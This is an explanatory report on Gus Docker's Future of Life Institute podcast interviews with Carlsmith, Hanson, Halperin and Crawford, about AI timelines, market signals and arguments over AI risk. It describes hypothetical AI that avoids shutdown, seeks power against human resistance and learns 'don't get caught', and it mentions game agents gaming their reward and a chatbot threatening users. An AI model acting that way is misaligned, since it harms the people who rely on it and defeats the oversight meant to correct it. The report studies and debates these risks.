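# Gus Docker's interviews with AI optimists and critics of AI-risk arguments

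## The podcast, its host and the argument that sceptical guests dispute

The Future of Life Institute Podcast is a series of long interviews about powerful technologies and how they may affect humanity's future. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), is a nonprofit that works to reduce existential risks, threats that could cause human extinction or permanently limit what humanity can achieve. FLI focuses on artificial intelligence, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change. It funds research, runs educational projects and lobbies the United Nations, the US government and the European Union.

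The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was a small, largely volunteer-run group until 2021, according to its *2022 Annual Report* (2023). It has since become an international campaigning organisation, and on AI it mostly calls for limits. In October 2022 it joined nine other groups in urging the European Parliament to put legal obligations on companies that develop general-purpose AI, according to the *FLI October 2022 Newsletter* (2022). The original draft of the EU's AI Act had left most of that burden with users. In March 2023 FLI's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.

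Gus Docker has hosted the podcast since 6 October 2022, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI) episode *Philip Reiner on Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2022) opened with Docker's introduction as the new host. The series began in 2015, and FLI had released 269 episodes by mid-2026. According to the biography in FLI's *Gus Docker*, Docker studied computer science and philosophy in Copenhagen and takes part in the Danish branch of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Before joining FLI, Docker ran a show of conversations about science and philosophy "from a utilitarian perspective", as Docker described it in *Utilitarian*.

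Docker was also a guest on the Foresight Institute's Existential Hope podcast, in the episode *Gus Docker* (2024), where Docker treated AI as a continuing existential threat but still spoke of the future with excitement. According to the institute's summary, Docker hopes for technologies that open up new kinds of experience and for a large improvement in mental health, with people able to manage their own well-being easily. Docker conceded that the far future is hard to picture, and compared the gap to the one between the Stone Age and today. Docker therefore wants much of the same future as the optimists who come on the show, but worries about whether humanity will reach it.

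The podcast's guests are, on the whole, more worried about AI than that interview might suggest. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists 2026 episodes in which Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group Control AI, argues for a global ban on AI systems that could outsmart humans, and Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, argues for purpose-built AI tools under human control instead of a race to replace people. Aguirre had already appeared to discuss an earlier essay, *Keep the Future Human*. In September 2025 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave an interview that FLI titled "Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction".

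Even the episodes about forecasting lean the same way. In April 2026 the forecaster Peter Wildeford argued that AI is neither a bubble nor a "normal technology", according to the Future of Life Institute (2026). "Normal technology" is shorthand for the view that AI will spread and change society at the pace of earlier major technologies, a pace set by people and institutions. There are exceptions, and many episodes cover other subjects, from climate change to AI companions. But the guests are not a representative sample of expert opinion.

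### The argument in four premises

Most of the worried guests rely on some version of one argument, and it needs a few terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend; a misaligned system pursues something else. The AI-risk argument then runs as follows:

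1. People will build AI far more capable than themselves, perhaps soon.
2. The goals of that AI may differ from the ones its makers intended. Developers do not write a modern system's behaviour line by line. They train it, and training can produce something capable that nobody fully understands.
3. Such a system could gain power against human resistance. Nearly any goal gives it a reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources.
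4. Trial and error may not catch the problem in time. Engineers usually learn from failures, but a system strong enough to defeat its makers leaves no second attempt.

If all four hold, people could permanently lose control of their own future. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who then studied existential risk from AI at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gave Docker the core of the argument in the Future of Life Institute's *Joe Carlsmith on How We Change Our Minds About AI Risk*. He said these systems are frightening because they will be so capable that people might be unable to stop them if they aimed at something people did not want. The talk *Will AI end everything* identifies this scenario, in which bad AI agents come to control the future, as the main source of very high estimates of doom.

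Each premise needs its own defence, and a person can reject one while granting the other three. Someone may expect superintelligence within ten years but deny the second premise, because they think ordinary training will give it roughly the right goals. Another may expect misaligned systems but reject the third premise, trusting rival systems, companies and armies to contain them. Another may think that flawed systems will fail early and without doing much damage, as flawed aircraft designs mostly do, so that engineers have time to repair them. And a person who puts AGI a century away may dispute only the words "perhaps soon". On that view, the delay doesn't reduce the danger, but it does change how much anyone can usefully do about it now.

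This is why p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, tells us little about when that person expects AGI. Some invented figures show the gap. Suppose one person is 95% sure that superintelligence will arrive this century, but gives misaligned goals a probability of 10%, a successful bid for power 30% if the goals are wrong, and a failure of trial and error 20% if the rest holds. Multiplied together, these come to about 0.6%. A second person gives superintelligence this century only 30%, and each of the later steps 80%. The result is about 15%. The second person has much more doubt about AI progress and a p(doom) some 25 times higher. (Both sums cover only the route through misaligned AI. Misuse by people would come on top.)

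People can doubt the argument without dismissing AI safety work. In 80,000 Hours' *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel questions the traditional case for AI risk but still ranks AI safety and governance well above most other areas to work in, partly because so few people work on them.

### What would change a sceptic's mind

Docker's interview with Carlsmith, published by the Future of Life Institute on 22 June 2023, is a good example of how such doubts arise. Carlsmith takes the risk seriously but laughed at it at first. At a picnic in Britain in 2013, someone from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, brought up AI risk, and Carlsmith asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. After reading *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the subject, Carlsmith looked for people who could explain why it was all obviously wrong, and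 an acquaintance replied, "what if it's just right?"

Carlsmith thinks much scepticism consists of waiting. Some people want to see experts agree, or presidents and prime ministers take up the matter, before they spend time on it. Others ask for a peer-reviewed paper or a laboratory demonstration, or point to something the current model cannot do. Carlsmith does not call this unreasonable, since nobody can examine every alarming idea, but asks how likely the missing evidence is to turn up eventually, and what sceptics will believe if it does. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) makes the same point about emotion, arguing that if people can foresee how worried they will feel when they encounter advanced AI up close, they should be that worried now.

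A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, and a consistent person's credence today equals the average of the credences they expect to hold later. If someone puts the risk at 1% and has a chance *q* of ever putting it at 10%, those futures alone contribute *q* × 10% to the average. The average is 1%, so *q* cannot exceed one in ten. In general, the chance that a credence will ever grow by a factor of *x* is at most 1/*x*. For example, someone who puts the risk at one in a million can have at most a one in a thousand chance of ever putting it at one in a thousand.

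Carlsmith's example was a future "GPT-7" that could solve Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. If a sceptic in 2023 gave that a one-in-ten chance and would have raised their estimate of the risk to 1% on seeing it, they should already have put the risk at 0.1% or more. In September 2026, as Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?", OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

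However, the rule has less force than it first seems to, because it applies only to people who agree that the event would change their estimate. Brilliant mathematics by a machine is evidence for the first premise, so a sceptic who disputes the second or third can see it happen and keep the same view. The rule also applies to people who are worried about AI. Someone who puts the risk at 50% but feels sure they will put it at 80% in five years has made the same mistake as the complacent sceptic, and so has someone who feels sure they will put it at 20%.

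Another doubt comes from the record of false alarms. Docker asked whether people disagree because some of them dismiss every science-fiction scenario as fantasy from the start. Carlsmith thought that something like this matters a great deal, and he defended a version of it. He argued that any specific story about the future needs evidence before it deserves attention, and that many predicted catastrophes never came. The example that stays with him is the "population bomb". It combined a rising graph of human numbers with a comparison to bacteria in a dish, and its conclusion turned out badly wrong, even though the argument was, on a first pass, simpler and more compelling than the one about AI. Forecasters use the term "outside view" for predictions based on the record of similar past cases instead of the details of the present one.

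But one can also start by imagining a second species on Earth, much more intelligent than humans, and asking how likely humans are to stay in charge. That framing easily leads to a high level of concern. Docker admitted that he felt his credence jump with each change of frame, and asked whether this was a sign of fundamental confusion. Carlsmith answered that reasoning under uncertainty is like this: one looks at the matter in several ways and tries to combine them, and there is no "royal road".

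That is honest, but it leaves the main question open. Neither Docker nor Carlsmith offered a rule for choosing between the frames, and each frame presupposes much of its own conclusion. People who group AI with the population bomb already assume that it belongs among the failed prophecies, while those who compare it to a rival species assume that it will have aims of its own, which is what the second premise has to establish.

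Carlsmith thought the discussion might be wrong to describe future AI systems as agents that pursue goals. Sometimes it also gives each agent a utility function, a single scale on which the agent ranks every outcome and tries to score as high as possible. Carlsmith would not call the danger a conceptual mistake, because agents with goals exist and someone could in principle build a hostile one. The narrower hope is that useful AI need not be the dangerous kind, so that people can get work out of systems that pursue no goals of their own. Carlsmith thought this harder than it looks, because although GPT-4 was not an agent in the relevant sense, a developer could quickly turn it into one by asking it what an agent would do next. Companies have since done this on a large scale, and by late 2026 leading models routinely work as agents. This weakens the hope but does not settle whether such agents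 have goals in the worrying sense.

Docker's hardest question for Carlsmith was whether any evidence could count against the argument. If AI is safe until it crosses some threshold of capability and then causes disaster at once, there will be no earlier accidents that kill ten people and then a hundred, so it is unclear how anyone would find out that the worry was mistaken. Carlsmith agreed that the sudden version of the argument has this defect, but said he would be surprised if no evidence appeared beforehand. In the bad futures he thought more likely, there are clear warning signs, such as systems misbehaving in tests and nobody understanding how they work, but development continues anyway because companies and governments are competing. He did not expect the warnings to take the form of a slowly rising death toll, because an AI that kills a million people and then loses has misjudged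 its own strength, and a system more strategic than its makers should rarely make that mistake.

A sceptic may still feel that Carlsmith weighs the evidence unevenly. When Docker suggested that a long run of releases without disaster might be reassuring, Carlsmith drew little reassurance from it, because nobody had predicted that those models would destroy the world. Yet Carlsmith did count the behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users in early 2023, as a mildly disturbing sign, while granting that it looked more like play-acting than the pursuit of a goal. The best defence is that Carlsmith also named developments that would be good news, and people can check whether they happen: researchers learning to understand and control the systems, companies refusing to deploy them, and governments slowing things down. Docker's complaint would be fair against someone who stayed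 just as worried even if all of these happened, since no evidence could change that person's mind.

### Three guests who disagree

In three of Docker's interviews, guests challenged the argument on different grounds. In November 2022, the economist Robin Hanson discussed whether it is too early to work on AI safety. In July 2023, Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, presented safety as a part of technological progress. In May 2025, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel discussed whether advanced AI can be aligned. This report covers these three because their objections overlap little and the interviews run from the month of ChatGPT's release to a time when several large companies had declared AGI their aim. The three guests do not represent AI optimists in general, and all of them agreed to argue their case on the podcast of an organisation that campaigns on the other side.

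The transcripts vary in quality. The Future of Life Institute's own transcript of the Reiner episode labels each speaker, but software produced some of the others, which don't name the speakers. The transcript of the institute's interview with Carlsmith spells the host's name "Gus Dauker" and seems to render the first name of Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, as "a laser". The speaker is usually clear because Docker asks and the guest answers, but the exact wording is less reliable than the line of argument.

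## Robin Hanson, November 2022: whether it is too early to work on AI safety

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, accepts that people may one day lose control of AI systems, but in 2022 he thought it was probably too early to do much about it. He told Docker this in the Future of Life Institute's *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), published on 24 November, six days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He mostly disputes the words "perhaps soon" in the first premise of the AI-risk argument, though he also trusts trial and error more than the fourth premise allows.

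As a graduate student in Chicago in the early 1980s, Hanson read about Eurisko, an AI program by Douglas Lenat, believed the "gushy" forecasts in the press, and moved to Silicon Valley in 1984 to join the AI boom (00:56 to 03:51 in the recording). He now sees that boom as one of a series, and told Docker that bursts of excitement and worry about AI come roughly every 30 years. He listed the 1910s, the 1930s, the 1960s, the 1980s and 1990s, and the 2010s, with an earlier alarm about machines taking jobs in the 1820s (04:15 to 05:35). The dates fit a 30-year rhythm only loosely, but his argument depends only on people having repeatedly forecast a sudden break with the past that didn't happen. Hanson also thought the latest boom was near its end (04:32), which turned out to be badly wrong.

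### The odds against contrarians

Docker asked whether Hanson was a contrarian among contrarians (06:04). Hanson replied that on many subjects a small, passionate group faces a large, indifferent majority. The passionate side knows more details and so tends to sound better in a debate, as do people who think the official account of the 9/11 attacks is a lie. An outsider therefore learns little from who sounds better informed, and should ask how often such groups turn out to be right. Hanson said they are usually wrong. If people have made the same kind of forecast five times and failed each time, he said, the chance that they are correct this time is perhaps no more than one in five (08:32).

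Docker objected that earlier forecasters may have had worse data or thought less clearly. Hanson answered that every contrarian group has a story about why it is different, but outsiders can still compare the evidence. He thinks the case for UFOs is better than the case for ghosts and fairies, and puts the chance that UFOs are aliens at about one in a thousand. He put the chance of fast AI progress at "more than one in a thousand" but wasn't sure how much more (10:09).

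The top of that range, one in five, is two hundred times the bottom, one in a thousand, and the record of past booms supports a figure near the top. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from a short record, gives 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* failures and no successes, so five failed booms leave one chance in seven. Hanson granted that one in five might deserve attention. The failed forecasts therefore can't show that the risk is negligible, and his case depends mostly on his argument about timing.

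### Cars, coups and locks

Hanson argues that the best time to work on a problem is when people can see fairly concrete versions of it. Someone in the year 1000 who foresaw cars could have worried about accidents, but could have done almost nothing useful about them without knowing how big cars would be, how fast they would go or how sharply roads would curve (12:23 to 13:07). Hanson treats misaligned AI as a failure of control, like a car leaving the road or a government falling to a coup. Preventing a coup requires knowing the form of government and what the plotters would need to seize, such as television stations or roads (16:42).

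Docker replied that people already could. He said that game-playing agents cheat. For example, an agent told to run as far as possible may run in circles, because that satisfies the rules (19:30). Hanson compared this with computer security. Banks and armies pay for strong protection, while makers of video games mostly don't because little is at stake, so a weakness in a game is no sign of a weakness in a bank. He added that he doesn't lock his backpack, but this doesn't mean burglars will murder him at home (21:12). He would worry about misbehaviour in applications where mistakes have serious consequences. Docker accepted that standard and moved on, perhaps too quickly. Hanson's analogy explains why developers tolerate faults in games, but Docker's example was about where the faults come from. If developers later use the same training methods to build systems for banks, a cheating game agent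 is evidence about those methods, even if little was at stake in the game.

Docker then asked whether waiting for serious evidence means waiting until it is too late (21:54). Hanson conceded that if nobody had invented locks, he would want somebody working on the idea. But he doubted that anyone could invent brakes before seeing a car, or know that brakes would work better than big bubbles on the front. He said an engineer at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have listed general safeguards, such as off switches, regulators and shields, but could hardly have gone further (23:48).

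He added that groups tend to plan too much. Projects costing over a billion dollars usually run late and over budget, and Hanson cited a book in which the physicist Freeman Dyson said that attempts to plan innovation mostly failed where trial and error worked (25:19 to 26:24). Docker did not press the obvious objection that trial and error works only if people can survive their errors and try again, as the builders of a late fusion reactor can.

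Hanson had addressed that reply three years earlier, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019. He granted that early work makes sense if AI arrives suddenly, in one place, too fast for anyone to respond. For him, the main question is how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes in a few large jumps. Suppose AI is expected, on average, to arrive in two centuries. If everything depends on one jump that could come at any time, the chance of it coming next year is about 0.5%, which Hanson agreed would be reason enough to act. If progress instead consists of thousands of small steps, AI might arrive 10% earlier or later than expected, and the chance of it arriving next year is close to zero. He thinks the history of technology supports small steps. In a later interview, Richard Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, he put the chance of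 a fast takeoff that ends the world below 1%.

Docker's other argument for starting early was that the world spends very little on AI safety, so even someone who thinks danger unlikely might regard the spending as a cheap hedge (26:24). Hanson answered that people could invest the money and spend it when the time is right. He added that fear takes enthusiasm away from useful work, brings regulation and crowds out other concerns about the future. He said a small budget that did not get in the way of anything else would reassure him (28:10). Docker then suggested a narrower claim, that AI safety gets too much attention among the few people who work on large future problems. Hanson called this "a plausible concern" (29:05).

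A fund helps if people later lack money, but it helps less if they lack researchers who have spent years on the problem. Hanson answered in 2019 that building a field makes sense only if the time it takes roughly matches the time until people need the field, and that AI was too far off for this. He also feared that early alarms would teach the public to ignore later ones. Whether it is too early to work on AI safety therefore depends almost entirely on the forecast of when advanced AI will arrive.

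### A century at the old pace

Hanson's forecast assumes that progress continues as before. Over 70 years, he said, computer hardware improved fairly steadily, doubling roughly every two years, and many algorithms improved about as fast (30:18 to 32:45). Most of the gains were useful only for particular tasks. Most of the world's income still went to human workers, and the share going to computers and software grew slowly. His milestone is when that share matches or passes the share going to people (35:53).

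To estimate the date, one asks experts how far machines have come in the last 20 years and how far they still have to go. If the remaining distance is five times the distance covered, the time left is five times 20 years, or 100 years. Hanson offered the five only as an illustration. His own past estimates came to several centuries (37:12), which means a ratio of 15 or more.

The formula is very sensitive to the assumption of constant speed. If each 20-year period covers twice the distance of the one before, the next covers 2*d* and the one after it 4*d*, and machines travel the full 5*d* in 35 years. Hanson can reply that computers improved exponentially during those 70 years, yet their share of income grew slowly. He also named things that could break the trend. Civilisation might collapse. People might learn to run copies of human brains on computers, the subject of his book *The Age of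 Em*, and then the economy might double every month instead of every 15 years (38:45). Or AI might suddenly become more general or improve much faster. Hanson thought this last change would leave signs, which he described to Docker.

### What investors seem to expect

Hanson said that if investors saw a revolution coming, they would bid up the prices of the most suitable computers and of the companies likely to own the software, and wages would rise for the people who build it (41:16 to 42:30). Docker pointed out that some of this had already happened, since machine learning researchers earned a great deal and Google was very valuable. Hanson replied that even a 5% chance that Google would be the pivotal company could raise its share price substantially. He preferred a comparison with earlier booms, and said technology shares had moved less over the previous ten years than in the dot-com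 boom of the late 1990s (45:08). This surprised Docker, who noted that markets have missed large changes before (47:51). Hanson didn't dispute that and went on to other measures.

Docker returned to the subject three years later with Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, in the Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)* (2025), published on 1 September 2025. Halperin looks at real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either way lenders become scarce and rates rise. The standard formula, with a term added for extinction, is

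*r* = *ρ* + *γg* + *p*

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, and *p* is the yearly chance of extinction. Take *ρ* as 1% and *γ* as 1. Growth of 2% and no risk of extinction give a rate of 3%. Growth of 30%, the figure Halperin uses for transformative AI, gives 31%. Growth of 2% with a 10% yearly chance of extinction gives 13%.

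Chow, Halperin and Mazlish set out the argument in January 2023, when real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. Either investors did not expect such AI within that time, or they were making a mistake worth about $1 trillion in the US Treasury market alone.

Share prices are harder to interpret. Faster growth raises future profits, but it also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them. In the simplest model, a share costs 1/(*r* − *g*) times its dividend. Substituting the formula for *r*, without extinction, gives a multiple of 1/(*ρ* + (*γ* − 1)*g*). If *γ* is 1, growth cancels out. If *γ* is 2 and *ρ* is 1%, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% cuts the multiple from about 33 to about 9. Economists disagree on whether *γ* is above 1, though Halperin's estimates suggest that it is (28:15 in that recording). This makes it harder to detect a coming revolution from economy-wide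 prices, as Hanson hopes to do. His comparison of technology shares with other shares is less affected, since Halperin also expects firms such as Nvidia to gain.

Docker's best objection was that people might save more if they expected very valuable new goods, such as medicine that extends life, and this would push interest rates down (28:47). Halperin ranked it among the two or three strongest arguments against the thesis, but pointed out that across 60 countries faster growth has gone with higher rates. He took Docker's question about wealth concentrated in a few hands nearly as seriously, because workers who fear losing their jobs also save more. Docker then asked how Halperin would argue with someone who expects AGI by 2027 or 2028. Halperin said that markets made him doubt such short timelines, but he also called himself "substantially more bullish" than the markets and had moved at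 least half his working time to the economics of AI (52:21). That is an odd position for a defender of market forecasts, but he explained that traders correct mistakes about the distant future slowly because a bet against them ties up money for years.

Real rates rose by two to three percentage points in the four years after the pandemic low, but Halperin thought the more likely cause was central banks fighting inflation. Even a clear signal from share prices would be little evidence about alignment, because optimists and pessimists who both expect very capable AI will often buy the same shares. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, noted that the investment advice he had heard from people worried about AI was mostly bullish, such as "buy Nvidia".

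### Twenty years of job data

Hanson's second kind of evidence was his own study of automation (48:31). In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2019) used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of US job were between 1999 and 2019, and checked what predicted the reported automation levels. Pay, employment and two published scores of vulnerability to automation together explained about 15% of the variation. The 25 most predictive of 251 job features from the occupational database O\*NET explained about 55%, and the strongest predictor was whether equipment sets the pace of the work.

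A new kind of automation should reach new kinds of jobs and so change which job features predict automation. Those features did not change over the 20 years, and jobs that became more automated did not, on average, gain or lose pay or workers. Similarly, an article from the Bureau of Labor Statistics found no general acceleration in job losses after 1999 in occupations that writers on automation often call doomed.

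The paper's conclusion, which Hanson reproduced in his Overcoming Bias post *Automation*, includes a caveat he did not repeat to Docker, that the experts' standards may have drifted. If "highly automated" meant more in 2019 than in 1999, automation could have grown a great deal without changing the ratings. Such drift would have less effect on the finding about which jobs get automated. On 5 May 2025 Hanson added a note to another post, *No Recent Automation Revolution*, saying Scholl had told him that five more years of data changed little. Those years end around 2024, before AI agents were doing much paid work.

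Hanson's last test was whether customers would pay. He had bet his colleague Alex Tabarrok that products like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would bring in less than $1 billion over about ten years. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the odds at about even (50:47). Hanson said even a billion dollars would be tiny in the world economy. Docker ended the interview without replying.

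### Hanson's signs since 2022

On the terms Hanson described, he has lost that bet by a wide margin. OpenAI's revenue had reached $10 billion by June 2025, according to *Mark Cuban says OpenAI 'earned every penny' of the $10 billion* (Paoli, 2025). Hanson's remark about scale still has some merit, since $10 billion is about a hundredth of one percent of world output.

Hanson said people would see a rush for computers, and investment has met that test more clearly. Halperin told Docker in 2025 that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had reached about 1% of GDP, comparable to the height of the dot-com boom. He also said the share price of Nvidia, which designs AI chips, had risen roughly 1,000% since January 2023.

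The evidence on automation is more mixed. Docker asked Halperin why models that do so well on exams and other benchmarks had not yet had massive economic effects (1:12:46 in that recording). Halperin thought this was partly because firms have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology, which took factories decades with electricity. In a Microsoft experiment, workers who used its AI assistant Copilot spent much less time on email but just as much in meetings. He also thought models might be less capable at work than their benchmark scores suggest, because benchmarks consist of narrow tasks with checkable answers.

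Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) criticises any attempt to forecast automation from benchmarks. Still, some economists now think the gap is small for certain jobs. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimated that about ten people with AI could do most of what the 35 people at the White House Council of Economic Advisers did when he ran it. Most forecasts for the whole economy remain much closer to Hanson's. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists on average gave a 14% chance to a scenario in which AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive by 2030. Even if progress is that rapid, the experts in the academic version expect annual US growth of only around 4% by 2050.

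By Hanson's own reasoning, faster progress is a reason to start safety work earlier. But he cared most about a more direct sign, which was systems getting out of control where much is at stake. Revenue and share prices don't show whether that is happening.

Still, Hanson's comparison with the year 1000 looks poor in hindsight. The agents of 2026 were developed from language models like GPT-3, which researchers could already study when he spoke, so the problem was more concrete than he suggested. He made a better argument in 2019, that concrete signs of trouble will appear before it is too late to act. His advice to wait works only if people act on those signs. Carlsmith also expected warnings, but feared that competition would keep companies and governments from heeding them.

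## Jason Crawford, July 2023: safety as a part of technological progress

Jason Crawford, unlike Hanson, thinks people should work on the dangers of a new technology before accidents happen. He considers this work a form of technological progress. Crawford was a software engineer, manager and startup founder for 18 years, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Jason Crawford*, and founded the Roots of Progress Institute, a nonprofit that promotes "a culture of progress".

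The Future of Life Institute released Docker's 86-minute interview with Crawford, *Jason Crawford on Progress and Risks from AI*, on 21 July 2023. Its page for the episode has timed chapter titles but no transcript, so this section draws Crawford's arguments from his essays and other interviews and does not include Docker's objections.

### How technology became safer

Crawford thinks each technological advance makes the next one easier. The Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Podcast* summarises his hope for the future as "protopia", a state of constant small improvement that never reaches a finished utopia. But progress also lets people do more damage. Crawford claims that safety can improve faster than the danger grows, and history mostly supports him on everyday risks. For example, if people fly ten times as much and each flight becomes a hundred times safer, deaths fall by 90%.

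Engineers learned much of this from disasters. In *Draft for comment towards a philosophy of safety*, Crawford wrote that people usually died before anyone worked out what had gone wrong. Hanson is mostly content with this kind of trial and error. Crawford thinks it is no longer good enough, partly because people tolerate less risk as life gets safer, and partly because a more powerful technology can do more harm in its first accident. He wrote that engineered pandemics or "rogue AI" might soon be far more dangerous than total war with nuclear weapons.

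His main example of foresight comes from biology. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some worried that a modified form of a monkey virus that can cause cancer might infect people. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments, and about eight months later they met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules. The rules matched the precautions to the estimated risk. The safest experiments needed little more than ordinary laboratory care, while riskier ones needed sealed facilities or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Most of the research then resumed.

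In The Roots of Progress' *A conversation about progress and safety*, an extract from an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Crawford said he had not studied Asilomar deeply but understood that it "went pretty well". He was less sure about later pauses, and had heard that biology laboratories still take unnecessary risks.

Asilomar shows that scientists can stop, think and carry on without giving up a whole technology. It was also a moratorium, and FLI had asked AI companies for one in an open letter four months before the interview. But a pause was easier for the biologists because there were few of them, they could name the experiments that worried them, and they could keep the organisms in sealed rooms. AI companies are competing for customers and investors, and the AI-risk argument concerns systems that, unlike bacteria, might work against their own containment.

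### Which technologies to hold back

Docker and Crawford spent about seven minutes on slowing down specific technologies, starting at 45:20. Crawford also discussed this with Fin Moorhouse and Luca Righetti, the hosts of Hear This Idea. Righetti doubted that anyone can sort technologies into good and bad, since nuclear physics led to both bombs and power stations. Moorhouse suggested funding protective technologies first, and guessed that this might be ten times better than funding all of biotechnology evenly.

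Crawford agreed that it "certainly seems better", though he couldn't say by how much. He called a system that finds new pathogens in wastewater a clear win. He said gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new abilities to study them, was perhaps a clear loss. He also wanted general-purpose protection, such as an antiviral drug that works as broadly against viruses as antibiotics do against bacteria, because it would help against unforeseen threats.

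Crawford's next, less convincing example was that very advanced nanotechnology could give people control over the climate, so climate change would stop being a problem. Moorhouse thought this was a worse example, for reasons he considered obvious. Righetti added that a tool strong enough to set the climate could do enormous harm in the wrong hands, and that general-purpose technologies are especially hard to stop or contain. Crawford accepted that technology "is not automatically good". He then asked which projects people wanted to fund, and suspected that the two camps would agree on a lot once they had to allocate money and write safety procedures.

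I think Righetti's point is the harder one to apply to AI. A government can fund wastewater monitoring without funding gain-of-function research because they are separate projects. But one AI model may be able to help develop both a vaccine and a weapon.

The speed of safety work also matters when a single failure would be permanent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a technology carries a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe and safety work halves that chance every ten years. The yearly risk eventually becomes negligible, but the total chance of catastrophe is about 18%, and more than half of it falls in the first decade. If safety work halves the risk every five years, the total is just under 10%. So someone can share Crawford's confidence that people will eventually make a technology safe and still think they should slow it down now.

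### Four lenses on AI risk

In *Four lenses on AI risks*, published by The Roots of Progress in March 2023, four months before the interview, Crawford described four ways of thinking about AI. Each compares AI with something people already know.

AI can be seen as software that will have bugs, because even its developers understand it poorly. Some of these bugs will appear only after release. Crawford thought bugs mattered most where AI controls vehicles, factories or power plants. The comparison with software suggests the usual remedies, such as testing, cautious release and repair.

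AI is also a complex system, like the financial system, which can look stable and then collapse with little warning. This is more worrying because a long run of good results may prove little. Still, economies have recovered from financial crises.

The comparison with an agent raises what economists call the principal–agent problem, in which people who act on someone else's behalf have goals of their own. A demagogue claims to represent the people while seeking power, and an employee may chase a bonus at the company's expense. Crawford didn't regard the chatbots of early 2023 as agents, but he wrote that companies would "inevitably" build and deploy AI that pursues goals. He expected some agents to learn to follow the rules and others to learn "don't get caught". Societies manage such behaviour in people with laws, reputations and limits on power. Crawford argued that AI should never get more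 freedom or less scrutiny than a human would.

Finally, AI might resemble a far more advanced culture or a more intelligent species. European empires quickly dominated other societies, and humans dominated other animals. In Crawford's best case, people join the advanced culture or live like well-kept pets. In the worst, AI enslaves them, exterminates them or drives them extinct through neglect.

Crawford suggested that how much people worry about existential risk probably depends on whether they find this last comparison far-fetched or obvious. That seems right, but more than one of the comparisons can apply at once. A buggy program can also be an agent, and Crawford described the species scenario as an extreme principal–agent problem, in which the agent is far more powerful than the people it serves.

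An untrustworthy employee and a rival species therefore differ mostly in power. A court can jail a corrupt official because the rest of society is stronger than the official. If AI systems became stronger than the rest of society, the same laws would offer little protection. Analogies, including Carlsmith's picture of a second species on Earth, don't show whether that will happen.

### How much risk Crawford accepts

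Crawford wrote in *Four lenses on AI risks* that AI would bring "extraordinary risks" as well as extraordinary benefits, and that he did not yet have solutions to any of the problems he described. The essay does not estimate p(doom).

He was more sceptical about a "hard takeoff", in which AI rapidly becomes far more capable than people. In a reply to James Babcock's question about it on the Progress Forum, included in *All of James Babcock's Comments + Replies*, Crawford called AI safety "a real issue". He said he couldn't prove that a hard takeoff would not happen, but he thought these scenarios were extremely difficult to reason about and involved a lot of speculation. He also thought safety was mostly a job for the people who develop and deploy the technology.

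A hard takeoff is difficult to reason about, which makes every estimate of its probability less reliable, including low ones. That difficulty is a good reason to distrust detailed stories about how AI would take over, but a weaker reason to expect that things will go well. Leaving safety mostly to developers is also risky if careful developers lose out to competitors, as Carlsmith feared.

In *What does it mean for AI to be “safe”?*, Crawford (June 2023) proposed four levels of safety because he thought people were arguing past each other. Level 1 includes the most destructive weapons and the most harmful drugs. Level 2 includes power plants and airliners, which only trained professionals may operate. Level 3 includes cars, which most people may drive with some instruction and perhaps a licence. Level 4 includes many household goods.

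Two people can therefore agree about what a chatbot does but disagree about whether it is safe, if one is comparing it to household goods and the other to cars. Under the AI-risk argument, misaligned superintelligence belongs at level 1, because even a trained professional could not operate it safely. Crawford added in the same essay that a technology is safe or unsafe only within a social system, including its laws. A car, for example, is safer in a country with driving tests and speed limits.

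### Solutionism, insurance and bounties

Crawford calls his attitude solutionism. The Foresight Institute's *Jason Crawford on How Technology Expands Human Choice and Control* describes it as an optimism that acknowledges risks and is proactive about solving problems. A solutionist about AI neither dismisses the danger nor concludes that nothing can be done. Because solutionism is an attitude, it needs policies to go with it.

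Docker and Crawford discussed three of them (insurance, subsidies and bug bounties) for under three minutes, starting at 1:10:43. The standard economic case for each is easy to explain, although Crawford may have argued it differently.

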